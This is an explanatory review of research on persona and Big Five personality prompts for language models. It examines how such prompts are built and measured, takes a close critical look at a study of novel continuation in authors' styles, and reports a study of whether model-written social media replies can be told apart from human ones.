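# Persona prompts and Big Five profiles in language models: when they improve output and when they degrade it

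## What a persona prompt contains and how its effects are measured

A persona prompt is text that tells a language model who it is, or whom to imitate, before it does a task. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues the text it receives, which is called the prompt. Chatbot developers usually put their standing instructions in a system prompt, a separate block that comes before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. A persona can go in either the system prompt or the user's message.

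People use persona prompts to continue a novel in its author's voice, to simulate survey answers from people they cannot afford to interview, or to get a better answer to a physics question by opening with an expert persona ("you are a physicist"). The results have been mixed. In one experiment, a prompt full of personal detail made imitations of novelists worse, while in another, personality cues improved synthetic training data. Interpreting these results requires knowing what the prompts contained and what the experimenters counted as an improvement.

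The four prompts below use the same invented task: "A neighbour has invited you to a street party on Saturday. Write a two-sentence reply."

| Prompt | Text before the task |
|---|---|
| No persona | (nothing) |
| Demographic cue | You are a 58-year-old Portuguese woman on a low income. |
| Biographical cue | You left school at sixteen, drove a delivery van for twenty years and now look after your grandson. |
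| Trait prompt | You are very introverted, very quiet and a bit irritable. |

The demographic cue states attributes, and the model has to infer what follows from them. The biographical cue supplies details the answer can draw on, such as the grandson, whom a model will probably use as an excuse for staying at home. The trait prompt contains no biographical facts and mostly affects the tone and whether the answer is yes. A combined profile puts all three into one prompt.

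### The Big Five and the words people use

Most trait prompts draw on the Big Five, also known as OCEAN after its initials, a model from personality psychology that places each person somewhere on five dimensions:

- Openness: curiosity, imagination, a taste for art and unfamiliar ideas.
- Conscientiousness: orderliness and self-discipline.
- Extraversion: sociability, energy and a readiness to speak up.
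- Agreeableness: kindness, trust and a preference for cooperation over conflict.
- Neuroticism: a tendency to anxiety, anger and low mood (some researchers score the reverse and label it emotional stability).

The Big Five model has relied on vocabulary from early on. According to the lexical hypothesis, ordinary language reflects the important differences between personalities. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg compiled pairs of adjectives, such as silent and talkative, that describe the low and high ends of each dimension.

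Traits also show up faintly in what people write. Researchers usually measure this by counting words by category. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* gives the example of comparing how often extraverts and introverts use words about the body, such as "nose" and "hips". *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022) pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people and 52 such categories. Word use was much more closely related to observers' ratings of personality than to self-ratings. For self-ratings, the strongest correlations between a trait and a category ranged from 0.08 to 0.14, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and the 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the variation in personality. For observers' ratings, the strongest correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, and the categories together explained 38.5% of the variation.

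This gives trait prompts some basis, though a thin one. In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) reasoned that web text mixes the writing of people with many personalities, that a model trained on it displays something like their average, and that the right prompt might bring out one of them. The training text also contains many descriptions of outgoing and anxious people, in fiction and elsewhere. A model may well have learned more from those descriptions than from the slight differences in how real extraverts write, and if so, we would expect a trait prompt to exaggerate the trait.

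### Three ways to write a trait prompt

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues used graded adjectives in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; peer-reviewed version published as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They started with Goldberg's list, and a psychometrician filled the gaps, bringing the total to 104 adjectives across the five traits and their narrower facets. They then added qualifiers to turn each pair of adjectives into a nine-level scale. For extraversion, level 1 is "extremely introverted", "extremely silent" and so on, level 4 is "a bit introverted", level 7 is the plain adjective "extraverted", and level 9 is "extremely extraverted". The finished prompt tells the model to match a description that starts with one of 50 stock self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", and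 ends with the adjectives.

Five traits at nine levels, combined with 50 self-descriptions, make 2,250 prompts. With each prompt, the model rated 300 questionnaire statements one at a time, so no answer could influence the next. The prompted level and the resulting score had an average correlation of at least 0.80 in 11 of the 12 models tested. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) still uses Goldberg's adjectives, cutting a 500-item set of adjective pairs down to the 40 that match his list.

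Jiang and colleagues use the model to help write the persona prompt. Their method, Personality Prompting (P²), starts from a naive prompt of the form "You are a/an X person". It replaces this with keywords from psychological studies or, for the low end of a trait, with antonyms that the model generates. The model then turns the keywords into a few sentences describing such a person, which become the persona prompt.

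They tested this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with a 120-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. Openness was 3.50 with no persona, 4.12 with the naive prompt and 4.54 with the portrait. The naive prompt raised conscientiousness to 4.96, and the portrait did not raise it further. Telling the model that it was neurotic lowered its neuroticism score from 3.12 to 2.83, while the portrait raised it to 3.75. A prompt about a single trait also changed other traits. For example, the portrait of an extravert raised conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.54 and lowered neuroticism to 1.58.

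The third approach gives each trait a number. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) wrote one sentence per trait describing high scorers, followed by a score, such as 7 out of 10 for openness. A longer version does the same for 30 facets. When they raised one trait's number from 0 to 90 in steps of ten and held the others at 50, questionnaire scores rose with it, and the correlations were mostly above 0.85.

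A correlation, though, measures whether the score rises with the number and is weak evidence that the score is at the right level. Cho and Cheong also drew all five numbers at random and measured the typical error (the root mean squared error) on a 100-point scale. Their best combination, Microsoft's Phi-4 with the short prompt and a ten-point scale, was off by 20.9 points, compared with 29.4 for the same model and scale with the facet-by-facet prompt. If the random numbers were spread evenly, a model that ignored its prompt and always scored 50 would be off by about 30.

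### What counts as better

A personality questionnaire can test whether a model took on the prompted traits, but not whether its output improved. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *BIG5-CHAT* that prompt writers often take their descriptions of behaviour from the same questionnaires later used to score the model. If the prompt contains the word "talkative", it is unsurprising that the model rates itself as talkative. Such answers also don't establish how far the traits carry over to behaviour, so experiments on persona prompts rely on several other measures.

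Correctness is the simplest measure. The task has an answer key, as with school mathematics problems or multiple-choice exams, and the score is the share of right answers.

Likeness to human text is harder to measure. A researcher can compare the output with what a particular author wrote, or can train a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) on human writing and run it on the model's. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores. It identified whether an author was high or low on a trait in 93.8% of unseen human posts. This accuracy is surprisingly high given the correlations psychologists find, and some of it may reflect regularities in the dataset other than personality. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the first five words of a post and a target trait. The classifier found the intended trait in 59.2% of the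 model's completions, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

Serapio-García and colleagues got a much stronger result from social media updates written by models. Depending on the model, the prompted trait level had an average correlation of 0.68 to 0.82 with the level that different software detected in the text. The free choice of topic and the use of extreme trait levels probably account for part of the difference. Across their four models, questionnaire scores and the personality visible in the text correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people. Serapio-García and colleagues take this as support for their method, but the same result would also appear if the models were exaggerating their assigned traits rather than expressing them as people do.

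Another measure is how well the model predicts a real person's answers. The prompt contains data about one individual, the model acts as that person's "digital twin", and the score is the distance between the twin's answers and the person's own. Cho and Cheong tried this with 17 graduate students, whose Big Five scores they wrote into the prompt. The error was about 1.8, compared with the figure of about 2.0 they gave for random traits. This is a small improvement, given that the prompt already contained a summary of the students' answers.

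Variety is a property of a set of outputs. Someone who needs a thousand customer complaints to train a filter gains little if half of them open with the same sentence. Common measures count how many word sequences recur across the set, or convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and average the distances between these lists.

The remaining method is to have people or models rate the output. Jiang and colleagues recruited 100 people to compare short essays that GPT-3.5 wrote with and without an induced trait. With the P² portraits, the raters recognised high extraversion 90% of the time but low conscientiousness only 45% of the time, which is no better than chance because they had two options. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a model judge, a language model that follows scoring instructions to score an output or pick the better of two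 texts. Cho and Cheong had three model judges read dialogues between two agents with different Big Five numbers and decide which agent had more of a given trait, or whether they were equal. The judges were correct 35.4% to 47.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and two judges scored 40.8% and 35.4% on the same set of dialogues. Big5-Scaler prompts thus appear very effective when measured by questionnaire but only slightly effective when model judges read the dialogues.

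One cue can easily raise a score on one of these measures and lower it on another. If the prompt for the street party makes the neighbour extremely introverted, the model might reply that crowds exhaust it and it would rather stay in with a book. A judge looking for introversion would give that reply full marks, but it would score lower on likeness because real introverts, going by the weak correlations in human writing, mostly send something like "Thanks, I'll try to pop by". A thousand replies written with this persona will probably all be about books and crowds. Using a different persona for each reply makes the set more varied, though each reply may still be a caricature. On an arithmetic problem, the introversion would at best do no harm.

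### Baseline and interaction

Any claim that a persona helps or hurts needs a baseline, which is the same model doing the same task with no persona in the prompt. Even without a persona, a model shows personality traits. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 4.00 on extraversion at baseline, against a human average of 3.41. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats dialogues with an unspecified personality as a record of the model's default character. Specifying a trait raised openness and neuroticism clearly above that default, but raised conscientiousness and agreeableness much less. One plausible reason is that post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, has already made it conscientious and agreeable.

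With two kinds of cue, a baseline and a combined profile are not enough. Consider invented scores, out of 100, for how closely a model's text resembles an author's:

| | No trait cue | Trait cue |
|---|---|---|
| No biographical cue | 60 | 64 |
| Biographical cue | 66 | 55 |

Alone, the biography adds 6 points and the trait cue adds 4. If the effects simply added up, the combined profile would score 70. It scores 55. The difference of −15 is the interaction, that is, the extent to which one cue's effect depends on the presence of the other:

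interaction = both − biography only − trait only + baseline = 55 − 66 − 64 + 60 = −15

The trait cue adds 4 points without a biography and subtracts 11 with one. An experimenter who tested only the baseline and the combined profile would see a drop from 60 to 55 and might well conclude that biographies and traits both lower the score, even though each raises it when used alone.

Serapio-García and colleagues found interactions of this kind in real data. When they changed the agreeableness setting from extremely low to extremely high in Flan-PaLM 8B, a small Google model, its median agreeableness score rose from 2.37 to 4.12. When the prompt also set the other four traits to extremes, the same change raised the score only from 2.88 to 3.52. The larger, 540-billion-parameter version kept more of the shift. Averaged over the five traits, setting them all at once reduced the shift from about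 2.0 points to 0.6 in the small model and from 3.7 to 2.5 in the larger one. Both models are old, and current ones may handle five instructions at once better. Every prompt also included a stock self-description, so the experiment fills only the bottom row of the table above and cannot show what the adjectives would have done without a biography.

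## Continuing a novel in its author's style

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, gave seven language models the opening chapters of a novel and had each one continue the story from eleven versions of the prompt. Literature students compared the results with the novelist's own next pages. Adding a profile of the novelist to the plainest prompt raised the students' average rating slightly, from 1.70 to 2.00 out of 5. Adding the same profile to the best prompt cut the rating from 2.90 to 1.40.

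So a cue that helps on its own can make the output worse when combined with another cue, as in the invented biography-and-trait scores above. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests, because each of these averages comes from only five continuations.

### Five novels and eleven prompts

The novels were Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, Stephen King's *Never Flinch*, Brandon Sanderson's *Wind and Truth*, Sophie Kinsella's *What Does It Feel Like?* and Louise Erdrich's *The Mighty Red*. All came out after the models did, so the models could not have learned the text in training, but they had very likely learned about the authors. Three of the books belong to well-known series (The Hunger Games, The Stormlight Archive and King's stories about the detective Holly Gibney), and the characters' names alone would identify the author.

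Every prompt contained roughly the first 5,000 words of the novel and an instruction to continue in its style. The baseline prompt also began "You are the novel author of", followed by the title, so it was already a minimal persona prompt. The experiment has no condition in which the model continues the text without a persona, so it measures only the effect of adding more detail to one.

Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of further detail. Three describe the author, and two come from an analysis of the opening chapters.

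| Cue | Contents | Example for *Never Flinch* |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic (their "persona") | Age, sex, nationality, writing habits, public image | A 77-year-old American man who aims for about a thousand words a day |
| Biographical (their "background") | Education, jobs, formative events | A poor childhood in New England, then work as a teacher and in an industrial laundry |
| Big Five | Trait levels and definitions of the traits | All traits high |
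| Linguistic | Frequent words, grammar, topics, tone | Frequent words include "holly", "izzy" and "says"; short sentences |
| Concept mapping | Abstract ideas paired with the ideas used to express them | "CRUELTY" is "FEELING" |

Concept mapping draws on conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that people understand abstract things through more concrete ones. English speakers talk about spending and saving time, for example, as if time were money. Zhang and colleagues used a program called MetaPro to find metaphors in the opening chapters and reduce them to pairs of concepts, which they put into the prompt as thematic inspiration. One pair for *Never Flinch* is "WAKEFULNESS" and "UPRIGHTNESS", perhaps from a phrase like "wake up". Almost anyone writing in English uses that metaphor, so it is hard to see how it would bring a text closer to Stephen King's style.

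The linguistic cue is a style guide made from counts. It lists the most common words and word pairs, describes the grammar in general terms, names the main topic words of each chapter and scores how positive or negative each chapter's tone is. Many of the common words are characters' names, so the guide contains some information about the plot as well as the style.

Another prompt merges the demographic, biographical and Big Five cues into a combined profile. The remaining four prompts draw on the combined profile, the linguistic cue and the concept mappings. Three of them each use a different pair, and the fourth uses all three.

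### Scoring style and plot

The largest of the seven models was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other six were small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model wrote ten continuations for every combination of prompt and novel. From each set of ten, Zhang and colleagues kept the one with the highest BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, here the real continuation. They used the score only to filter out broken output, since all the scores were close to zero. This left 7 × 11 × 5 = 385 texts.

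OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then scored all 385 texts for style and structure. For style, it compared each text with the real continuation and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the same person had written both. It was instructed to ignore the topic and attend to features such as punctuation, modal verbs, rare words and humour.

The structure score involved more steps. GPT-4 Turbo broke both texts into events, each with its characters, a location and a short description of the main action. A program compared every event in one text with every event in the other:

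event similarity = 0.35 × characters + 0.15 × location + 0.50 × action

The program then paired up the events so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and threw out any pair that scored below 0.5. The final score, from 0 to 1, combined how similar the surviving pairs were, what share of the events had a partner (the coverage) and whether the pairs came in the same order:

structure = 0.6 × average similarity + 0.2 × coverage + 0.2 × order

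Suppose each text has five events and only one pair survives, with a similarity of 0.6. The order term is zero when there are fewer than two pairs, so the score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40. If no pair survives, the score is 0. No score can fall between 0 and 0.3, because a single surviving pair adds at least 0.6 × 0.5. The baseline prompt averaged 0.098 over its 35 texts, so at least 24 of them had no event in common with the real continuation.

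This isn't surprising, because the structure score largely measures luck in guessing the plot. A perfect imitator of King could easily score zero. The opening of *Never Flinch* breaks off as two detectives, Izzy and Tom, walk down a corridor to question a sick man in a solarium. King's next chapter leaves them there and turns to Holly Gibney, at her desk filling in insurance forms. A description of King's childhood or sentence length wouldn't help anyone predict that.

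For the human ratings, Zhang and colleagues took the continuation that the judge scored highest overall for each prompt and novel, across all models, which gave 55 texts. Five students of literature or English saw each text beside the real continuation, without knowing its model or the judge's score. They rated style and structure, and gave a separate overall score for how plausible it was that one author had written both passages. The scale ran from 1 ("very different") through 3 ("moderately similar") to 5 ("very similar").

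### The ratings

| Prompt | Students: overall | Students: style | Students: structure | Judge: style (1–5) | Judge: structure (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 2.91 | 0.098 |
| Demographic | 2.40 | 2.90 | 1.80 | 2.66 | 0.112 |
| Biographical | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 2.94 | 0.055 |
| Big Five | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2.71 | 0.126 |
| Combined profile | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.70 | 3.09 | 0.107 |
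| Concept | 2.40 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.94 | 0.103 |
| Linguistic | 2.20 | 2.60 | 1.80 | 2.83 | 0.113 |
| Concept + linguistic | 2.90 | 3.40 | 2.60 | 3.06 | 0.167 |
| Profile + concept | 1.90 | 2.60 | 1.20 | 2.83 | 0.084 |
| Profile + linguistic | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 2.66 | 0.090 |
| All three | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 2.51 | 0.122 |

Students rated even the best combination, concept mappings with the style guide, just below "moderately similar", and they rated the baseline closer to "different" than to anything better. Among the single cues, the demographic cue and the concept mappings did best. The Big Five cue did not change the overall score and the biographical cue lowered it by 0.10, so any benefit of the combined profile might come entirely from the demographic part.

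In the students' overall scores, the gains from the two cues in the winning pair simply add up. Concept mappings raise the baseline score by 0.70, the style guide raises it by 0.50, and the two together raise it by 1.20. Zhang and colleagues describe the pair as a synergy, in which one cue makes the other more useful. The separate ratings show some sign of this, since the pair's gain exceeds the sum of the individual gains by 0.4 for style and 0.6 for structure.

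The sample outputs for *Never Flinch* give a better idea of the quality than the averages do. The baseline text follows Izzy and Tom into the solarium, where the sick man contradicts himself from one sentence to the next. In the text generated with the combined profile, the sick man strolls in with a can of Diet Coke and a shopping bag, and later has a handbag in each hand. In the text generated with concept mappings and the style guide, Holly finds that her Prius has turned into a Ford pickup and has a long, circular conversation with a man who cleans cars. Zhang and colleagues judge this text the closest to King, partly because it keeps to Holly's point of view. The style guide may explain this, since "holly" comes first in its list of frequent words and the model could pick the right character from that without any insight into how King writes.

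### What the profile does beside other cues

The calculation from the previous section also applies here. Four prompts each have a counterpart that nominally differs only in whether it includes the combined profile.

| Other cues in the prompt | Students' overall score without profile | With profile | Change | Change in judge's style score | Change in judge's structure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
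| None | 1.70 | 2.00 | +0.30 | +0.17 | +0.009 |
| Concept | 2.40 | 1.90 | −0.50 | −0.11 | −0.019 |
| Linguistic | 2.20 | 1.70 | −0.50 | −0.17 | −0.023 |
| Both | 2.90 | 1.40 | −1.50 | −0.54 | −0.045 |

If the effects simply added up, the profile would be worth +0.30 in every row. The interaction is the distance from that figure:

- with concept mappings: 1.90 − 2.40 − 2.00 + 1.70 = −0.80
- with the style guide: 1.70 − 2.20 − 2.00 + 1.70 = −0.80
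- with both: 1.40 − 2.90 − 2.00 + 1.70 = −1.80

Adding the profile to the concept mappings and style guide together causes a loss close to the sum of the losses from adding it to each separately. The profile seems to affect both cues in the same way, with little sign of an additional problem when all three are combined. Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to profiles being indirect and noisy signals.

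The judge's scores change in the same direction in every row. The profile raises them slightly when used alone, lowers them when added to either cue, and lowers them most when added to both. This is the best evidence that the interaction is real, because the judge's averages cover 35 texts per prompt, from all seven models, while the students' cover only five. It isn't independent confirmation, because the students' texts come from the same pool. On the judge's style scale, which also runs from 1 to 5, the largest drop is about a third as large as in the students' ratings.

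The experiment cannot show which part of the profile made the output worse, because Zhang and colleagues paired the text-derived cues only with the merged profile, never with the demographic, biographical or Big Five cue alone. It is quite possible that King's age and daily word count would have done no harm beside the style guide and that his life story caused the whole drop, or the reverse. Three more prompts, each adding one part of the profile to the best-performing pair, would have done much to separate these effects. Without them, the experiment provides evidence against this combination of cues but very little about Big Five prompts in themselves.

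### The judge and the students disagree

The judge ranked the combined profile first of the eleven prompts for style, but the students gave its style 2.40, the same as the baseline. The students ranked the demographic cue second for style, while the judge ranked it near the bottom. The correlation between the two style rankings across all eleven prompts is only about 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge has a blind spot for text written from a profile. That may be so, but the profile only narrowly came first. If the judge gave whole-number scores, the averages imply totals over the 35 texts of 108 points for the profile, 107 for concept plus linguistic and 102 for the baseline. The judge's and students' scores also cover different texts, because the judge's averages include all 35 continuations and the students saw only the judge's favourite for each novel.

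*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a model judge can reward the wrong thing. In this study, a language model imitated 50 bloggers. In one version, the model read an author's posts, wrote a description of the style, and then wrote new posts from the description alone. A model judge, which had drawn up its own list of each blogger's stylistic traits, found 54.2% of those traits in the new posts, 42.7% in genuine posts by the same bloggers, and 38.4% in posts written without any information about the author. The imitations scored higher than the genuine posts, which is reason to doubt the scores. Sawant attributes the gap to circularity, since both the description and the judge's checklist come from a language model listing whatever stands out.

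A program trained to recognise authorship scored posts written from descriptions (0.502) and impersonal posts (0.484) as almost equally similar to the real author's writing. Two different human bloggers averaged 0.626, so by this measure all of the generated text was further from its target than a random stranger's writing would have been. The profile in the novel experiment described a life, not a style, so the circularity doesn't directly apply there. But if a model's prose differs from human prose by more than people differ from each other, small changes in a judge's style score are weak evidence that a cue has brought the text closer to a given novelist's style.

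### How much of this could be chance

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues write that the winning pair outperforms the other prompts "significantly", but they report no significance test. They give standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary around their average, for everything except the students' overall score. For the students' style ratings, they range from about 0.8 to 1.4 points, which is large on a five-point scale.

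Suppose, for a rough calculation, that overall scores vary from novel to novel with a standard deviation of 1 point. An average over five novels then has a standard error (its typical distance from the average over very many novels) of 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45. If the cues made no difference, the gap between the highest and lowest of eleven such averages would still typically be a little over three standard errors, or about 1.4 points, which is close to the actual gap of 1.5.

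If the cues have no effect, the same calculation for the judge gives an expected gap of about 0.8 for style and 0.11 for structure. The actual gaps are 0.6 and 0.11.

These estimates probably overstate the noise, because some novels are harder to imitate than others under every prompt, and that variation doesn't affect a comparison between prompts that use the same five novels. Scores for each novel would allow a proper paired test. The published averages alone are not enough to conclude that a half-point difference between two prompts is real. The drop of 1.50 is more likely to be real, especially as the students' structure ratings fell from 2.60 to 1.20 with fairly small standard deviations. But it is also the gap between the best and worst of eleven prompts, where chance is likely to exaggerate the difference most.

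In a separate count, continuations written with the Big Five cue shared an average of 1.2 characters with the real text, compared with 0.8 at baseline. That was second only to the winning pair, and the cue also came second on shared events and on the judge's structure score. A definition of openness gives a model no information about the plot, such as which characters appear in the next chapter, so the cue's high rank on these three plot measures is a reason to put little trust in the other differences on them.

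All 33 of the students' average ratings are multiples of 0.1. Five students rating five texts make 25 ratings, and the average of 25 whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.04, so a figure like 1.70 cannot be exact. The researchers may have rounded to one decimal place and printed two. They also excluded low-quality ratings without saying how many, so the averages may be based on fewer than 25 ratings.

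### What else differed between the prompts

Even a real difference in scores might not come from the cue a prompt is named after. The case for the Big Five cue is the weakest. The sample prompt for *Never Flinch* calls all traits high and then defines each in general terms, such as openness as the extent to which someone is curious and imaginative. Nothing in it is specific to King. It also assigns high neuroticism without comment, which is odd. The templates for the combined profile and for the prompt with all three cues include "all traits are high" as fixed text, with blanks only for details that vary by novel, so all five novelists may well have received the same personality. If so, the cue cannot help a model distinguish Stephen King from Sophie Kinsella. It is also far cruder than the nine-level adjective scales of Serapio-García and colleagues.

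The source of the personality assessments is unclear. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the novelists' public interviews and statements and to evaluations by two invited psychologists. According to a note under the sample prompt, ChatGPT-5 collected the information after receiving interviews with the author. These accounts could both be true if the psychologists reviewed ChatGPT-5's output, but the paper doesn't connect them.

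The prompts differed in wording and layout as well as in cues. The prompt with the style guide requires the continuation to "strictly match" the established voice, and both it and the concept prompt put an instruction after the opening chapters, right before the model starts to write. The prompts with personal cues and the prompt with all three cues put everything before the chapters, and the three-cue prompt also lacks the strict wording. The position and firmness of the instructions may therefore explain some of the gain from the text-derived cues and some of the loss when the profile was added to them. The appendix has no template for any of the pairs, including the winning one, so readers cannot tell which layout they used.

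Length is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues limited the prompt and continuation together to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the Gemma models could handle no more. The opening chapters took up between 5,937 and 6,974 tokens, leaving 1,218 to 2,255 for the cues and the new text. For four of the five novels, that is less than the length of the real continuation, even with no cues. A prompt with a persona, a life story, five trait definitions, a style guide and a list of metaphors would leave much less room, and a short continuation contains fewer events that could match. This could explain part of the fall when the profile was added, but not all of it, since the winning pair used up space too. The paper doesn't give output lengths by prompt. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a later story-continuation experiment, avoided the problem by setting each target to the word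 count of the human ending and reporting the lengths that the models achieved.

On the judge's style scale, scores varied much more across the seven models, from 2.11 (Gemma 7B) to 3.46 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), than across the eleven prompts. For each prompt, the students rated only the judge's favourite of 70 texts, ten from each model. A Gemini text might therefore represent one prompt and a text from a tiny Llama model another, and the paper doesn't say which model wrote which. This selection would also make a cue look useless if it improved the typical continuation but not the best one.

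All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Only the two Llama models are labeled "Instruct". The names listed for the Qwen and Gemma models normally refer to versions that haven't been trained to follow instructions. If the study used those versions, four of the seven models were poorly equipped to act on any persona prompt. A current model can process far more than 8,192 tokens and write a coherent chapter, and nobody knows whether the profile would still worsen its writing.

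### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment or taken the obvious next step of testing each part of the profile alongside the text-derived cues, though several later experiments are similar.

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, built a test from the work of 217 AI researchers. Given a researcher's earlier papers, a model has to work out the background, motivation, approach and solution of one of that researcher's later papers on a new topic. A judge model scores the answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects of consistency with the researcher's habits of thought. Compared with the earlier papers alone, a Big Five prompt raised nine of the ten average scores (five per model) by 0.04 to 0.21 points in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and lowered the tenth by 0.06. Word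 overlap with the researcher's actual text fell from 24.1 to 21.7 in Llama and from 22.1 to 21.6 in Qwen.

Here the model had a trait cue as well as a large amount of the person's own writing, and the judge's scores rose slightly. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the Big Five part spoiled the novelists' profiles, because no human readers rated the version with the Big Five prompt, and the gains are about the size of those that the students in the novel experiment failed to confirm.

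In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) combined nearly every kind of cue to make Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate one of them in live chats. The prompt contained about 25,000 tokens of his old messages, a 3,300-token autobiography, a style profile, and adjectives based on his Big Five scores from a 120-item questionnaire. When he and the model were in the same chat, his friends mistook the model for him in 7 of 20 rounds. A perfect imitation would be chosen about half the time, and 20 rounds are too few to tell 35% from 50%, so the combination did not clearly fail here. They did not test a version without the Big Five profile, so their results don't show whether it helped or hurt the imitation.

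Biographies look more useful when the prompt contains none of the author's writing. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write first chapters of new novels, some from a one-line request and others from a long prompt that included a biography of about 100 words for an invented author modelled on a real novelist. Wilkens compared the chapters by cosine similarity, which is higher for texts that are more alike in content and style. Literary fiction chapters from the one-line request had an average similarity of 0.682 to each other. With the long prompt this fell to 0.580, below the 0.635 of real prize-nominated novels. The chapters' similarity to the real novels also rose, from 0.525 to 0.541, and it rose more for mysteries, from 0.486 to 0.564.

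The long prompt also told the model to write as an expert novelist, aim for a literary prize and plan the chapter first, so the improvement can't be attributed to the biography alone. Wilkens also had a different goal, which was to produce chapters by many imaginary authors. Those chapters should vary, and giving each author a different life is a natural way to achieve that. Someone who wants the next chapter of *Never Flinch* already has 5,000 words of King's writing in the prompt, so a summary of his childhood would add much less.

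The larger experiments on imitating named authors mostly leave biography out. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) covers 50 authors, ten times as many as Zhang and colleagues. Its prompting condition used 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, or further training on an author's books. According to the paper's subtitle, fine-tuning produces expert-level writing.

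## Writing social media replies and user messages that pass for human

In the novel experiment, a profile of the author seemed to make the output worse when the prompt also contained cues from the text itself. Short online messages allow a similar comparison on a much larger scale, because researchers can collect thousands of them and train a program to tell real ones from a model's. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) did this with replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. The model's replies were harder to detect when it was shown things the user had written. Giving it a description of the user didn't help, and sometimes made the replies slightly easier to detect.

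### A trained classifier as the judge

The data covered 250 users from X, 492 from the Reddit forum r/politics, and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts, each treated as one user. There were 20 real replies for each user, or about 16,000 in total. Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) wrote one-sentence replies to the same messages, imitating each user. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

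Pagan and colleagues used BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts, to classify replies as human or generated. They trained it on equal numbers of each, then tested it on replies it had not seen. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing. They call the method a computational Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's.

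They built up the prompt in steps, and each step kept everything from the one before.

| Step | What it adds | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A request for a concise reply | – |
| Persona | A description of the user's interests, style and usual topics, which GPT-4o wrote from past replies | None or a slight rise for most models |
| Style examples | Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down 2 to 6 points |
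| Retrieved context | Earlier posts by the user that are relevant to the message | Down 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the collected replies | Mixed, with large rises for some models |

With the persona alone, detection accuracy never fell below 85%. The best combination of steps lowered it to between 75% and 85% for most of the models without instruction training. Generating 20 replies and having another classifier pick the most human-looking one usually lowered it by a further 5 to 10 points. The headline figure of 70% to 80% is for this optimised output, so even the best replies were still fairly easy to detect.

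The persona failed even though it described how the user writes, which most of the novelists' profile did not. Pagan and colleagues suggest that models can adapt to a user well enough but lack the specific details. If a description only calls someone sarcastic and informal, the model will probably default to a generic version of sarcasm. Ten real replies show how long the person's sentences are and whether they use full stops.

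The classifier only judged whether a human or a model had written each reply, though, so a persona could make the replies sound more like a particular user without changing the score. The persona also stayed in the prompt at every later step, so the experiment cannot show whether the style examples would have worked better without it.

Emotional tone was the most persistent sign that a reply came from a model. Toxicity (how rude or hostile a reply is) remained among the most useful clues on X and Reddit after optimisation, while hashtags and emoji mattered less. Post-training may be part of the reason, since models without instruction training were generally harder to detect than their instruction-trained versions. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the small ones. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current frontier models may do better.

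### Sounding human and saying the same thing

Pagan and colleagues also used cosine similarity to measure how close each generated reply was in meaning to the real one. The prompts that made replies harder to detect lowered the median similarity from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit, and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

Suppose someone posts that the council is closing the swimming pool, and the real user replied "they shut ours in march, absolute joke". A model that answers "lol of course they are" could easily pass for human but has missed the point about the other pool. "It's so disappointing to see another community pool close" is nearer in meaning and sounds like a chatbot. (These replies are invented.)

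From each set of 20 candidate replies, Pagan and colleagues chose one for its similarity to the real reply and one for its chance of fooling a classifier.

| Median similarity to the real reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best prompt, most similar of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
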